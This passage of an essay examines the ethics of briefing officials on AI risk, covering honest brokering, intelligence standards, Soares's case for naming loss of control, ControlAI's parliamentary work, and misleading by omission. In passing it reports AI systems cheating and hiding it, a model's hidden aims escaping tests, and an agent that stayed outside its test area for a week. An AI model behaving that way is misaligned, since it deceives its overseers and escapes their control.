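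An official who asks about AI and biological weapons may be in a similar position. If the adviser thinks she is asking about the smaller danger, a broker's duty is to say so and let her decide whether to change the subject. Briefing B can be good brokerage only if the adviser does something like this first. The adviser doesn't have to persuade her. If she replies that another office deals with loss of control, the adviser can in good conscience go on to biological weapons.

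Gluckman and colleagues insist that officials must be able to trust a broker to be neutral, and warn that a broker who seems to shape advice to attract research funding loses that trust. An AI safety researcher who briefs officials on loss of control of AI and recommends more money for AI safety research will be suspected of doing this, even if the recommendation is sound.

### Rules for people in the middle

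Specialists who link researchers with policymakers are often called knowledge brokers or boundary spanners. An article on the LSE Impact Blog distinguishes their work from advocacy and science communication by its regular, two-way exchanges. An official who sees the same adviser every month, rather than for a single briefing, can learn how that adviser thinks, ask about what was missing last time and notice when the adviser keeps returning to a favourite subject.

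The ethics of the job received little attention until recently. Cvitanovic, Partelow and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for ethical boundary spanning between science, policy and practice*, propose twelve principles, each with practical behaviours, attitudes and actions. They drew the principles from experience, so the list records what practitioners have come to think is right, not which rules have been shown to work. They also want organisations to build ethical reflection into the work from the start, which they call "ethics by design". This is sensible, because an adviser will struggle to notice a bias that everyone at their organisation shares.

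Bortolus, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Brokers at the Science-Policy interface*, looked instead at who the brokers are and what they want. Working in biosecurity and environmental management, they identified seven groups:

- professional societies and academies
- expert groups with a government mandate
- charities, foundations and think tanks
- universities and research institutes
- Indigenous organisations
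- industry bodies
- consultants

They also listed twenty incentives that connect these groups with researchers and policymakers. According to the list, policymakers always want translation from a broker, while brokers always want influence and financial gain. The list came from workshops and debates among the researchers and invited experts, so it is informed opinion and doesn't measure how strong each incentive is. Still, it fits poorly with the idea of a broker who wants only to clarify the options.

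Bortolus and colleagues add that the groups differ in who sets their agenda. Government expert groups and research organisations tend to base theirs on policymakers' requests, while sponsors strongly influence the agendas of industry bodies, consultants, charities and think tanks. One person can also belong to several groups. A university scientist who advises an AI company and sits on a government panel could give the same briefing in any of three roles, and the official may not know which.

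They write that knowledge brokering is among the least regulated parts of policymaking. They call for codes of conduct and for public disclosure of how participants were chosen, what conflicts of interest they have and how they weigh evidence. Disclosing how evidence is weighed would help the official in the running example most, because an adviser who had to explain why biological attack was on the agenda would have to admit that loss of control had seemed less likely to persuade.

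### Can anyone be an honest broker?

Critics of Pielke's scheme deny that facts and values can be separated as neatly as his examples of tornadoes and abortion suggest. The American Scientist review argues that the line between the two kinds of politics moves as knowledge grows. People once regarded driving a large car as a matter of taste, for example, but climate science has made it look more like a harm to others. Values also enter earlier, when researchers decide what to measure and how. With AI, somebody has to decide whether a "catastrophe" means a million deaths or the permanent loss of human control with no deaths at all, and the 10% figure depends on that decision.

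Pielke can reply that he offered the roles as ideal types, or simplified models, and never claimed to have found them in pure form. Gluckman and colleagues likewise accept that no broker can be entirely free of values. An adviser can still come closer to that ideal, for example by telling an official what "catastrophe" covers in a forecast, which takes ten seconds and lets her apply a different definition if she prefers.

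A related objection, close to Elabbar's point about the museum curator, is that choosing which options to display is itself a judgment. Pielke compares honest brokers to travel websites such as Expedia, which show people what they could do and not what they should do. But somebody decides the order of the hotels on those sites, and few travellers look beyond the first few pages. The objection is sound, so "I only presented the options" is never a complete defence. Advisers can partly meet it by explaining how they made the list and asking what the official expected to find on it.

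The American Scientist reviewer also doubts that experts always help by widening the options. In 1984 the Warnock report in Britain proposed allowing scientists to experiment on human embryos, under state regulation, only up to 14 days after fertilization. Many people think this compromise helped science and the public because it narrowed the choice. It is a good counterexample to the idea that experts should always broaden a debate, but it only slightly weakens the role view, because the British government had set up the committee to make recommendations and the committee made them openly.

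Smith more bluntly calls the honest broker, a person with no agenda, institutional interest or prior values, "a unicorn". He recalls asking two staff directors of a congressional science committee, one Republican and one Democrat, whom they turned to most often for scientific advice. This was at a conference in Washington in 2003, and the mostly academic audience was taken aback when both said they would call their favourite lobbyist. Lobbyists were quick, knew what the committee needed and presented both sides fairly, because a lobbyist caught giving bad information would be ruined.

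The story counts against the claim that only neutral people give good advice. It also supports the claim that advisers should be open about their roles, since the two directors knew they were talking to lobbyists. But it is one anecdote, and fear for one's reputation deters false statements better than omissions. A staff member can look up a wrong figure the next day, but can catch an omission only if they already know there was something to mention.

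### What intelligence analysts already have to do

US intelligence analysts have formal duties as advisers under Intelligence Community Directive 203, a short set of analytic standards that the Director of National Intelligence first issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. Several of these standards are relevant to recasting a risk.

Analysts must make their work relevant to the customer (the official who will use it) and address its implications, which could mean explaining threats, context or opportunities for action. An analyst who described a new foreign missile in engineering terms but never mentioned which bases it could reach would fall short. In many cases, the directive therefore obliges an analyst to use the listener's terms rather than merely permitting it.

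The same directive requires independence from political considerations. Analysts must not distort or shape an assessment to promote a particular audience, agenda or policy. Under the two requirements together, an analyst may pick a subject because it bears on the official's responsibilities, but may not drop one because the official won't like it. In Briefing B, the adviser leaves out loss of control because the official would find it far-fetched, but the official's taste has no bearing on whether the danger falls within her job.

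The directive also requires analysts to express uncertainty and explain where it comes from. It gives them standard terms for seven bands of probability, such as "likely" for 55% to 80%. The adviser's 10% for loss of control becomes "very unlikely" (5% to 20%), and the 2% for a biological attack becomes "almost no chance". Both translations are correct in the official's professional language, but both could be disastrous. An official may dismiss a risk described as "very unlikely", although she would never board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. An adviser who uses the standard terms should also give the number and say how bad the outcome would be.

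Analysts must keep evidence apart from assumptions and judgments. When an argument depends on an assumption, they must state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. For loss of control, one such assumption might be that tests will fail to detect a model's hidden aims. A briefing that met this standard would separate what researchers have observed in tests from what the adviser expects of later models and, where possible, list the signs that would change the adviser's mind. When PZ Myers complains about experts who offer opinions without showing how they know things, he is in effect saying that they would fail this standard.

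Finally, the directive calls for analysis of alternatives, meaning other explanations of the evidence and other ways events could unfold. It treats this as especially important when an unlikely event could have very serious results, and both dangers in the example fit that description. An analyst covering catastrophic risk from AI would have little reason to include the 2% danger and omit the 10% one. The standard also allows Briefing C if it is openly labelled as a worst case.

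The directive binds the agencies' own analysts, not outsiders who visit them. But officials who read such assessments every day may assume that a visitor has followed similar rules, especially if the visitor hands over a page of "key judgments" with a confidence level beside each. An outsider who uses both the format and the vocabulary is claiming the analyst's role. An outsider who has come to argue for a personal view therefore has a reason to say so early on.

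### Four people give Briefing B

Suppose that four different advisers, all with the same private estimates, give the official Briefing B.

The official knows that a laboratory employee works for a company that sells AI models. She will expect some loyalty to the employer, but may also think that nobody is better placed to warn her about the company's models. Briefing B describes the danger from outsiders who abuse the product but leaves out the danger from the product itself. This omission suits the company, even if the employee was only trying to keep the official's attention. To pass the role test, the employee would have to say whether the briefing gives the company's position or a personal view, and whether the company has put any subject off limits.

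A think-tank researcher's duties depend largely on the invitation. If the official asked the institute's biosecurity programme for a talk on biological weapons, the researcher can speak about those alone. But if the researcher came as an independent expert on the dangers of AI, the official will assume the talk surveys those dangers. A researcher who then covers only biological weapons has claimed a broker's authority without giving the broad survey expected of a broker. Being open about the role may also mean saying who funds the research and what the researcher believes about AI.

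A campaigner has the clearest role. ControlAI campaigns openly about the danger of superintelligent AI, so officials have little doubt about what it wants. A campaigner for DNA screening could be equally open, and nobody would expect them to review every other risk. Giving Briefing B seems acceptable under Pielke's test in this case, as long as the campaigner doesn't also claim to be describing the gravest risks from AI.

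A government evaluator, who tests models for a public institute, comes closest to being a science arbiter. If the official asked how much current models would help someone make a biological weapon, the evaluator can report the test results and stop there. The 2% estimate goes beyond those results because it depends on guesses about who might attempt an attack, so the evaluator should label it a judgment. If she asked which danger from these models should worry her most, Briefing B is a wrong answer to a factual question about the evaluator's own assessment. This is the clearest failure of the four, because an official has the least reason to suspect a public tester of holding something back.

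The test is most useful with the researcher and the evaluator, where the same words are honest or misleading depending on what the official asked and whom she thought she was asking. It is much weaker with the campaigner. Suppose the campaigner begins by saying, "I represent a group that wants compulsory DNA screening," and then gives Briefing B. The official allows for a campaigner's zeal and cuts the 2% to 1%. This is a sensible response to an honest declaration, but it moves her further from what the campaigner believes, because the campaigner privately puts the two dangers together at 12%. Knowing the campaigner's position on screening gave her no reason to suspect a second, larger danger. In the earlier calculation about silence, she was protected only because she already had loss of control in mind.

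## The case for naming the gravest danger outright

The campaigner could have prevented that misunderstanding by adding that they thought loss of control was the larger danger. Some people who work on AI safety think every adviser who believes this should say so at the start, whatever their role and even if it sounds strange.

Nate Soares has made the best-known case for naming the gravest danger outright. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost every mental task. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) describes a dinner with an elected American official at which Soares urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AI might help Iranians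 work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were "much bigger than that". He feared that a superintelligence would wipe people out, and thought this could start within three years.

The official was less timid than the guests had assumed when they tailored their message. This is only one dinner, and Soares chose the story because it supports his view, but advisers who tailor a message have to guess what the listener will accept, and they can guess wrong.

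### What Soares means by courage

Soares uses "courage" to mean saying what you think the real problem is, which has little to do with tone. An adviser can still politely tell a senator that he needn't agree, offer to go through the evidence whenever he likes, and work with him in the meantime wherever their interests overlap. Soares's test is whether the adviser has "straightforwardly named the key issue" and conveyed how serious it seems to them. He distinguishes this from alarming the listener as much as possible.

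One of his examples of cowardice is a speaker who says we can all agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make biological weapons, but is really worried about superintelligence. Briefing B makes the same substitution. In another example, the speaker says the danger deserves attention even if its probability is tiny, while privately thinking the probability is substantial. This speaker names the right danger but understates its probability, so the remark isn't a translation either.

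Briefing A should pass Soares's test, because it names loss of control and doesn't play it down. He is therefore arguing mostly against substitution, and an adviser could accept nearly all of his argument and still talk to security officials about capabilities and warning times. But he also objects to some mild vocabulary, including the word "risks", which he thinks suggests something unlikely. He says it's a bit cowardly to propose a talk about "gravity risks" when a car is hurtling towards a cliff and you could shout "STOP".

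That comparison suits Soares, who expects disaster, better than it suits an adviser who puts the chance at 10%. Blunt language can misstate what such an adviser believes. One commenter on the essay, who rejects the title of Soares's book, pointed out that an adviser can say without embarrassment that there is a real threat to humanity's survival and that society should do more about it. The adviser needn't claim that everyone will die. Another commenter, arguing as someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at about 25%, said they could not honestly announce that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop". Some ways of stopping might make things much worse, as Iranian leftists discovered after calling for an end to the Shah's regime.

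### Why not begin with the more acceptable danger?

Advisers often assume that officials will find warnings about biological weapons easier to accept than warnings about loss of control. Soares thinks they are often mistaken and that they test the assumption badly. If someone is visibly ashamed to mention extinction, the listener may react poorly to the shame. He also suspects that people mistake their own discomfort at saying something unusual for evidence that it would be poorly received. This is plausible, but it makes his claim hard to refute, because he can attribute the failure of any blunt conversation to the speaker's delivery.

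Discussing the acceptable danger also uses up time. If the official spends all forty minutes on biological weapons, she has none left for loss of control, however well the briefing goes. How much this matters depends on what else the adviser could have achieved in that time.

Soares also argues that substitution confuses people trying to understand the situation. An official who keeps hearing AI researchers talk about biological weapons will reasonably conclude that those are the main problem. Soares fears that a member of Congress who has just started thinking about superintelligence could even stop after such a briefing, because the experts in the room don't seem to share those thoughts.

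Soares adds that advisers can turn potential allies into opponents. Senator Ted Cruz said AI regulation would put the United States behind China, and J. D. Vance said it would entrench existing technology companies. Soares thinks both men had heard a proposal to regulate a normal young industry and opposed it on those grounds. Neither remark shows that they would have supported rules to prevent extinction. When an interviewer later asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Soares was encouraged that Vance was discussing the right problem, but some of Soares's friends thought the answer showed Vance was determined to race.

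Finally, Soares says that substitution seems "fishy", because it is unclear why people who really believed that AI might kill everyone would ask companies for annual reports. He and Yudkowsky write in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online supplement to their book, that a speaker's arguments about a secondary danger will tend to sound slightly wrong for the same reasons that the speaker considers it secondary. In Briefing B, the official might wonder why an AI specialist has come to see her about a 2% risk that mostly concerns biologists. An adviser who talks about biological weapons this year and returns next year to say that loss of control was always the greater danger may also have to explain why they didn't say so earlier.

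Soares doesn't show how often officials notice. Those who don't have no reason to complain, so an adviser can't learn much from a lack of complaints.

### Would solving the smaller problem help?

The supplement also argues that measures that work against deepfakes or AI-assisted bioterrorism are quite different from those that would stop a company from building a superintelligence. Soares and Yudkowsky concede that the remedies overlap a little, but think it extremely unlikely that the world will arrive at an adequate response to superintelligence by accident while focusing on something else.

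The earlier choice between two programmes, in which DNA screening removed 1 percentage point of risk and AI monitoring removed 2, shows how this could outweigh a difference in persuasiveness. Suppose that after Briefing B the official has a 60% chance of funding the screening, whereas after a blunt briefing on loss of control she has only a 40% chance of funding the monitoring. The expected reductions in risk are

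Briefing B: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 percentage points

Blunt briefing: 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 percentage points

The blunt briefing does more good, although it is less likely to succeed. This holds as long as its chance of success is above 30%. If the official thinks the blunt adviser is a crank and that chance drops to 10%, Briefing B is three times as useful. Briefing B would also win narrowly, at 0.9 points, if the remedies overlapped so that the screening programme came with security rules that removed another half a point of risk from loss of control.

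An adviser might hope to get the benefits of both approaches by starting with the familiar danger and working up to loss of control. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that there may not be time. Someone who had spent about a year at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI, raised a different objection in the comments under Soares's essay. They had once believed that people who joined over other complaints would come to worry about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral case. But when PauseAI persuaded the organisers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share its material, it got no response. Campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The commenter now wants PauseAI to put extinction first in everything it does. The failure is useful evidence, though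 officials in a briefing may respond differently from artists on Facebook.

In 2026 a think-tank director who briefs European and international officials complained that policymakers were still worried about "the wrong risks". That April, Anthropic had restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its ability to hack. The director found that the news helped when talking to ministers' advisers about cyberattacks, but most of them didn't go on to consider other risks, and some asked whether it was all hype. If a real leap in AI hacking doesn't make officials think about loss of control, a briefing about hacking probably won't either, unless the person giving it explains the connection.

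The director blamed AI safety groups for part of this. About ten organisations had prepared a joint submission to an international consultation without naming any specific risk, because they feared that officials who disagreed about the risk would dismiss the whole letter. The director's think tank declined to sign and sent its own. The director had an interest in the argument, which was partly a plea for funders to spend more on this kind of work. But the director also conceded, as Soares might not, that it can be sensible to hold back at a first meeting if the official could adopt a useful measure without understanding catastrophic risk.

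### Honesty and effectiveness

Most of these arguments concern effectiveness: whether officials find biological weapons easier to accept, whether discussing them wastes time or loses allies, and whether the remedies overlap. An unscrupulous adviser could agree with Soares on every one of these points and speak plainly because it works.

The argument about confusion is both practical and moral, since a confused official makes worse decisions and may also have a complaint against the person who confused her. The argument about fishiness is also partly moral, because it assumes that the speaker is hiding something, but the harm it describes happens only if the listener notices. The supplement makes the moral objection directly, beginning its list of problems with "It's not honest". But it says little about why an adviser who makes only true statements about biological weapons would be dishonest.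 That depends on whether someone can deceive by leaving something out.

Soares reports that people accuse him of trying to escape a painful choice between honesty and effectiveness. He essentially answers that advisers seldom face this choice, because honesty works better. That answer depends on the evidence. If a careful trial found that officials did more about loss of control after hearing Briefing B, his practical arguments would favour substitution, and he would have to rely on his moral argument.

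Soares also suggests a way for advisers to check their own motives. When some people in Washington protest that they sincerely care about biological weapons, he asks whether those weapons would still be their first priority if the whole world already agreed that the race to superintelligence was suicidal. A biosecurity specialist might well say yes, but the adviser in Briefing B would have to say no. Although nobody else can check the answer, the question helps advisers tell whether they have carefully ranked the dangers or are guessing what will be popular.

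### The dispute over California's SB 1047

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made AI companies take some precautions against catastrophes. Both houses of the legislature passed it, by 49 votes to 15 and 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it, saying that because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, it might give the public a false sense of security.

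While the bill was still in draft, Soares had advised its supporters to be much more explicit about extinction and to include rules strong enough to prevent it. A friend of his who had helped draft the bill thought the veto proved this advice "dead wrong". The friend believed the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have become law. Soares thought its supporters had been too timid to make its purpose clear. He argued that by asking for little more than annual safety reports, they had implied that such reports would be a fairly good answer to the problem.

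Soares admits that the veto didn't help settle the disagreement, since he and his friend could each fit it to what they already believed. The friend did shift a little after seeing the book's endorsements, which were "slightly breaking" the friend's picture of the Overton window, the range of opinions people can express in public and still be taken seriously. But the friend remained unsure that the bill should have been blunter, and plain speaking might have failed in 2023 even if it works in 2025.

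The sharpest criticism came from a commenter the others call Buck, apparently Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research. He took Soares to be saying that people in politics should always describe an issue as it looks to them, regardless of the Overton window or the listener. He called the strong version of this claim "obviously false", though he thought it might be good advice for Soares and for many of the people they both know. He thought a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it, since the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. He agreed that officials in Washington had become more receptive, but attributed this "almost entirely" to improvements in AI.

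Soares replied that he had wanted a differently designed bill that openly addressed extinction, not the same bill with more restrictions. He recalled saying at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more good for the public debate, though he admitted that hindsight might have improved his memory. He had begun meeting congressional staff in Washington in the summer of 2023, and found them receptive enough that he proposed writing a book. The dinner with the official took place in late 2024, before the release of the DeepSeek model that noticeably changed the conversation. He also thought that examples of AI systems cheating and then hiding it had changed the conversation at least as much as improvements in capability had, and that blunt people had brought many of those examples to Congress.

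Shlegeris makes the stronger case about whether the bill would have passed, because Soares remembers expecting his own version to do worse and names nobody it would have won over. The argument about Washington is harder to settle. AI systems were improving in the same years that people like Soares were meeting officials, so officials may have grown more worried because of either or both. If Shlegeris is right, officials who never met a blunt adviser should have become almost as worried as those who did, but neither man compared the two groups.

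### Seven national security professionals

Soares's most relevant evidence for briefing security officials comes from the endorsements he and Yudkowsky sought from various well-known people before publishing their book. By Soares's count, they approached only seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they didn't have time, perhaps to decline politely.

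The endorsements appear in the book's supplement. Fiona Hill, once a senior director on the White House National Security Council, called the book's analysis "chilling". Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, gave the qualified statement. He doubted that AI was on course to cause human extinction, but allowed that his doubt might be "a failure of imagination on my part" and thought the book's proposals for safeguards deserved serious consideration. His reply is the most useful of the seven for an adviser because he had read the bluntest available version of the argument, disagreed with its conclusion, and still wanted prudent steps against the worst cases.

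Five of the seven gave strong praise, but seven is a very small sample. Even if it were a random sample of such professionals, the true share who would give strong praise could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 96%, and it wasn't random. A book also gives its authors far longer than forty minutes to make their case. The six who replied with statements had left the government posts for which the book's supplement identifies them, so they could speak more freely than serving officials. Most of the elected officials whom Soares and Yudkowsky approached declined to comment, though some praised the book in private.

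### ControlAI's briefings in the British Parliament

ControlAI has tried plain speaking on many more people. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, describes the results in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff. ControlAI asked lawmakers to support a short statement that begins by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. All the staffers and MPs who first saw it predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had signed.

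García Martínez admits she sometimes believed the prediction herself. She now thinks campaigners should be willing to change a peripheral detail because of a few reactions, but should want much more evidence before giving up their central message. This seems a reasonable rule for an adviser who has dropped loss of control from a briefing because one official rolled her eyes.

The statement is blunt, but its second paragraph also warns that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", which gives a defence-minded MP a familiar reason to sign. It also attributes the concern about extinction to experts, a deliberate choice that García Martínez (2025) explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. If she announced that AI might cause extinction, the listener would ask how, and she would have to prove it on her own authority. So she shows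 parliamentarians the experts' statement, lets them read the names, and then explains what worries those people. This adapts her introduction to the listener while keeping extinction as the main danger.

García Martínez does have a rule that limits tailoring: "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." She warns that a campaigner who changes the message to please one party will lose the trust of everyone who compares notes. The rule still allows an adviser to choose examples that suit the listener. An adviser would break it by telling a security official that the main danger was biological weapons and telling AI researchers the same week that it was loss of control. Giving everybody Briefing B would not break the rule, because all the listeners' notes would match. The rule is also harder to enforce in national security, where officials often can't discuss a briefing with outsiders.

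ControlAI's record refutes the prediction that nobody would sign. It is much weaker evidence that naming extinction works better than leaving it out, because ControlAI didn't offer a milder statement to a comparable group of lawmakers. In 2026, lgonza, a pseudonymous member of the Torchbearer Community, and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They counted 125 ControlAI supporters by 5 May, after sixteen months of outreach, or about 94 a year. Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature bill, had won about 45 a year. The comparison suggests that ControlAI recruits quickly, but none of the other eight campaigns asked for action on superintelligence in gentler language. The two writers also acknowledge a conflict of interest, since their group collaborates with ControlAI.

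The people who heard the briefings had partly selected themselves. García Martínez found many of them by writing to parliamentarians she didn't know, and those who gave her 45 minutes were probably more curious about AI than those who ignored her. Not every signatory decided independently, either. After the first 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to sign once people they trusted had done so. García Martínez also credits the spread of deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. Later events may have helped too. Fortune (2026) reported in July that an OpenAI agent had been outside its test area for a week before the company realised. All this is compatible with Shlegeris's view that people have been persuaded mostly by AI itself.

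Support from MPs and peers has not yet changed government policy. In September 2026 more than 70 of them, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill that would ban superintelligence in the UK. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the government did not support it. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that ControlAI had drawn up the bill and that private members' bills, which individual MPs introduce, very rarely become law. In November the MP Ben Lake prepared to lead a non-binding debate, which Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called the first in the House of Commons on the subject.

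The campaign has relied heavily on security language. The letter to Burnham called superintelligence a "national and international security threat", and the bill covers systems that could seriously damage UK security. In March 2026 MPs had already proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems in an "AI security or operational emergency". So the group that most prominently insists on saying "extinction" to British lawmakers also describes the danger in terms suited to people who think about national security.

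The government's refusal doesn't show that the plain message failed, either. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, and about one between a minister and ControlAI. Most of the ministers who would have had to adopt the policy had probably never heard the briefing.

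## How a true briefing can leave a false belief

Soares and Yudkowsky call it dishonest to talk about a secondary danger in place of the one you fear most. An adviser who has just given Briefing B could reply that every sentence in it was true. Whether that is a good reply depends on what a reasonable official would conclude from the whole briefing. She might come away wrong about how large a danger is, what kind of danger it is, or how it ranks against others. (She might also be wrong about why the adviser came to see her, but that is a separate question.)

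### What listeners take speakers to mean

People often convey more than their words state. The standard explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). In one of his examples, a driver standing beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open or that it has petrol to sell, but the driver assumes both because the reply would otherwise be pointless. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way an implicature. If the passer-by knows that the garage closed last year, the reply is true but leaves the driver with a false belief.

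Listeners can draw such conclusions because they treat a conversation as a joint effort and expect each person to contribute what its purpose requires. Grice divided this expectation into four groups of maxims, or rules that speakers normally follow:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe is false or lack adequate evidence for.
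- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Briefing B would pass a check of its transcript for errors, but that check tests only Quality, and the briefing falls short on Quantity. Grice illustrates this maxim with the example of helping someone mend a car. If they need four screws, they expect you to hand them four, not two or six. Similarly, an official who wants to know the gravest risks from AI needs to hear about a danger that the adviser considers five times as likely as the one under discussion.

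Not every omission misleads. *Grice on Implicature*, a summary of the theory, quotes his example of a professor's reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy. The letter praises only the student's English and regular attendance. It leaves out philosophical ability so blatantly that any reader will notice and understand that the student's ability is poor. The adviser in Briefing B leaves out loss of control quietly, and the briefing goes smoothly only if the official doesn't notice. Grice warned that someone who quietly breaks a conversational maxim is liable to mislead.

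He contrasted this with opting out, in which a speaker makes it plain that they won't say more, as in "My lips are sealed." An adviser bound by a confidentiality agreement can do the same. Two maxims can also clash. A person who is asked where a friend lives but knows only the region answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." Anything more exact would be a guess, and the listener can tell that the speaker doesn't know the town. An adviser who thinks the 10% figure is too shaky to present faces a similar clash between Quantity and Quality, and Grice's example suggests giving a vaguer answer rather than staying silent.

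A speaker can also cancel an implicature by adding a few words, as in "There's a garage round the corner, but it may be shut." This is the easiest repair for Briefing A, which may lead the official to picture a foreign government behind the hostile system and so mistake the kind of danger. The adviser can add, "I don't mean that anyone would be directing it." In Briefing B, the adviser could say, "I'm not suggesting that this is the largest risk."

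### What the official learns from silence

As the earlier comparison with a campaigner showed, an official who takes the adviser for a neutral expert will read a good deal into silence. The same kind of calculation shows how an adviser can prevent this. Suppose that before Briefing B, the official gives a 50% chance to the statement "this expert thinks loss of control is the greater danger." She assumes that an expert who thought so would mention it 90% of the time, and that one who didn't would still mention it 20% of the time, perhaps to explain why it was overblown. If the adviser finishes without mentioning it, her belief falls to

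(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.05 / 0.45 ≈ 11%

She has reasoned correctly from sensible assumptions and is now fairly confident of something false.

Prior knowledge protects her only partly. If she had known that AI safety researchers usually worry about loss of control, she might have started at 80%. She would still have dropped to 33% after the same silence, because an expert who doesn't hold the view is eight times as likely to stay silent about it as one who does.

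The official's false belief about the expert's view will also affect her own ranking of the dangers, because she invited an expert to help her assess what she can't easily assess herself. Suppose she would give a 70% chance to loss of control being the greater danger if she knew the expert thought so, and a 20% chance if she knew the expert didn't. Her estimate would be 45% before the briefing and about 26% afterward, whereas one sentence stating the expert's actual view would have raised it to 70%.

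The adviser could instead begin, "Today I cover only biological misuse." An expert of either opinion would then say nothing about loss of control, so the official learns nothing from the silence. She still hasn't heard about the larger danger, but her belief stays at 50%.

That result assumes she infers nothing from the choice of subject. If the adviser chose it, she may suspect that experts tend to pick whatever worries them most. Suppose she thinks an expert who ranks loss of control lower would choose biology 60% of the time, and one who ranks it higher only 20% of the time. Her belief then falls to 25% even with the announcement. The adviser can prevent this by explaining the choice: "I picked biology because your office can do something about it this year, not because it's the biggest danger."

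Sometimes the setting makes the limit clear without anyone stating it. If the official called a meeting about screening DNA orders, she would hardly expect a visitor to bring up loss of control. She might put the chance at 10% for an expert who ranked that risk higher and 5% for one who didn't.

| Setting | Chance of silence if the expert ranks loss of control higher | Chance of silence if not | Official's belief after silence |
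|---|---|---|---|
| Open briefing on AI risks | 10% | 80% | 11% |
| Adviser announces the limit and explains it | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Official asked only about biology | 90% | 95% | 49% |

Grice describes something close to this as contextual cancelling, where the circumstances remove an implicature that the same words would usually carry. It works only if both people know the circumstances. An adviser may have agreed on a narrow subject with the official's assistant, who wrote only "AI briefing" in the diary. The adviser then thinks the limit is obvious while the official expects a survey, which the adviser can check with one question at the start.

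The purpose of a conversation can also change as it goes on, as Grice noted. An official who asked only about biology may, after half an hour, ask whether there is anything else she should worry about. Her original request then no longer explains why the adviser leaves out other risks. Replying "No, that covers it" would be a lie, and adding only another detail about viruses would mislead her much as covering only biology in an open briefing would.

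### When the choice of wording is itself a clue

A shopper who can convert "95% fat free" into "5% fat" may still wonder why the manufacturer chose one wording over the other. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, introduced a stricter test than logical equivalence. Two frames are "information equivalent" only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them, and logically equivalent frames can fail this test.

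Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the idea with minced beef. Shoppers rate it more highly when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". Researchers have often treated this as a bias, because "lean" sounds nicer. Shoppers may instead be inferring different comparisons from the labels. "75% lean" suggests that mince is usually less lean than this, and "25% fat" suggests that it is usually less fatty. A shopper who pays more for the first packet because of this inference may be reasoning quite well. Sher and McKenzie argue that responding differently to two frames shows irrationality only when the frames are information equivalent.

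This makes listeners look more rational, but it weakens the defence of a speaker who relies on the arithmetic. If most mince in the shop is 85% lean, a shopper who reads the first label will be misled about how that mince compares with the rest, even though the number is true.

An adviser can do the same with the size of a risk. "There is a 10% chance that we lose control" sounds like a warning, while "There is a 90% chance that we keep control" sounds reassuring and suggests that people had expected worse. An official who doesn't know what other experts think has little besides the wording to judge by when deciding whether 10% is high. If the adviser thinks it is alarmingly high, the second wording misleads her, even though she could easily work out the first from it.

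This fault is less serious than the one in Briefing B, because she at least has the number. The adviser can also easily fix it by giving both figures and stating the comparison outright, for example by saying that 10% is far more than anyone would accept from a nuclear power station.

### Is misleading any better than lying?

Many people feel that if you must deceive someone, it is better to do it without lying. In *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul accepts that lying differs from misleading but disputes the moral importance of the difference.

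According to a review of Saul's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds roughly that people lie when they say something they believe to be false while taking themselves to be vouching for its truth. She sets aside irony, metaphor and slips of the tongue. In January 1998, President Bill Clinton said of Monica Lewinsky, "There is not a sexual relationship." The relationship had ended months earlier, so if "is" referred only to the present, he misled viewers without lying.

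By this definition, the adviser in Briefing B doesn't lie either. Briefing C is harder to classify because the adviser doubts the claim about a rival's AI weapon, which is not quite the same as believing it false. The setting matters too, since a speaker vouches for a claim when answering the question "What do you know?" but not when describing an imaginary attack in a war game.

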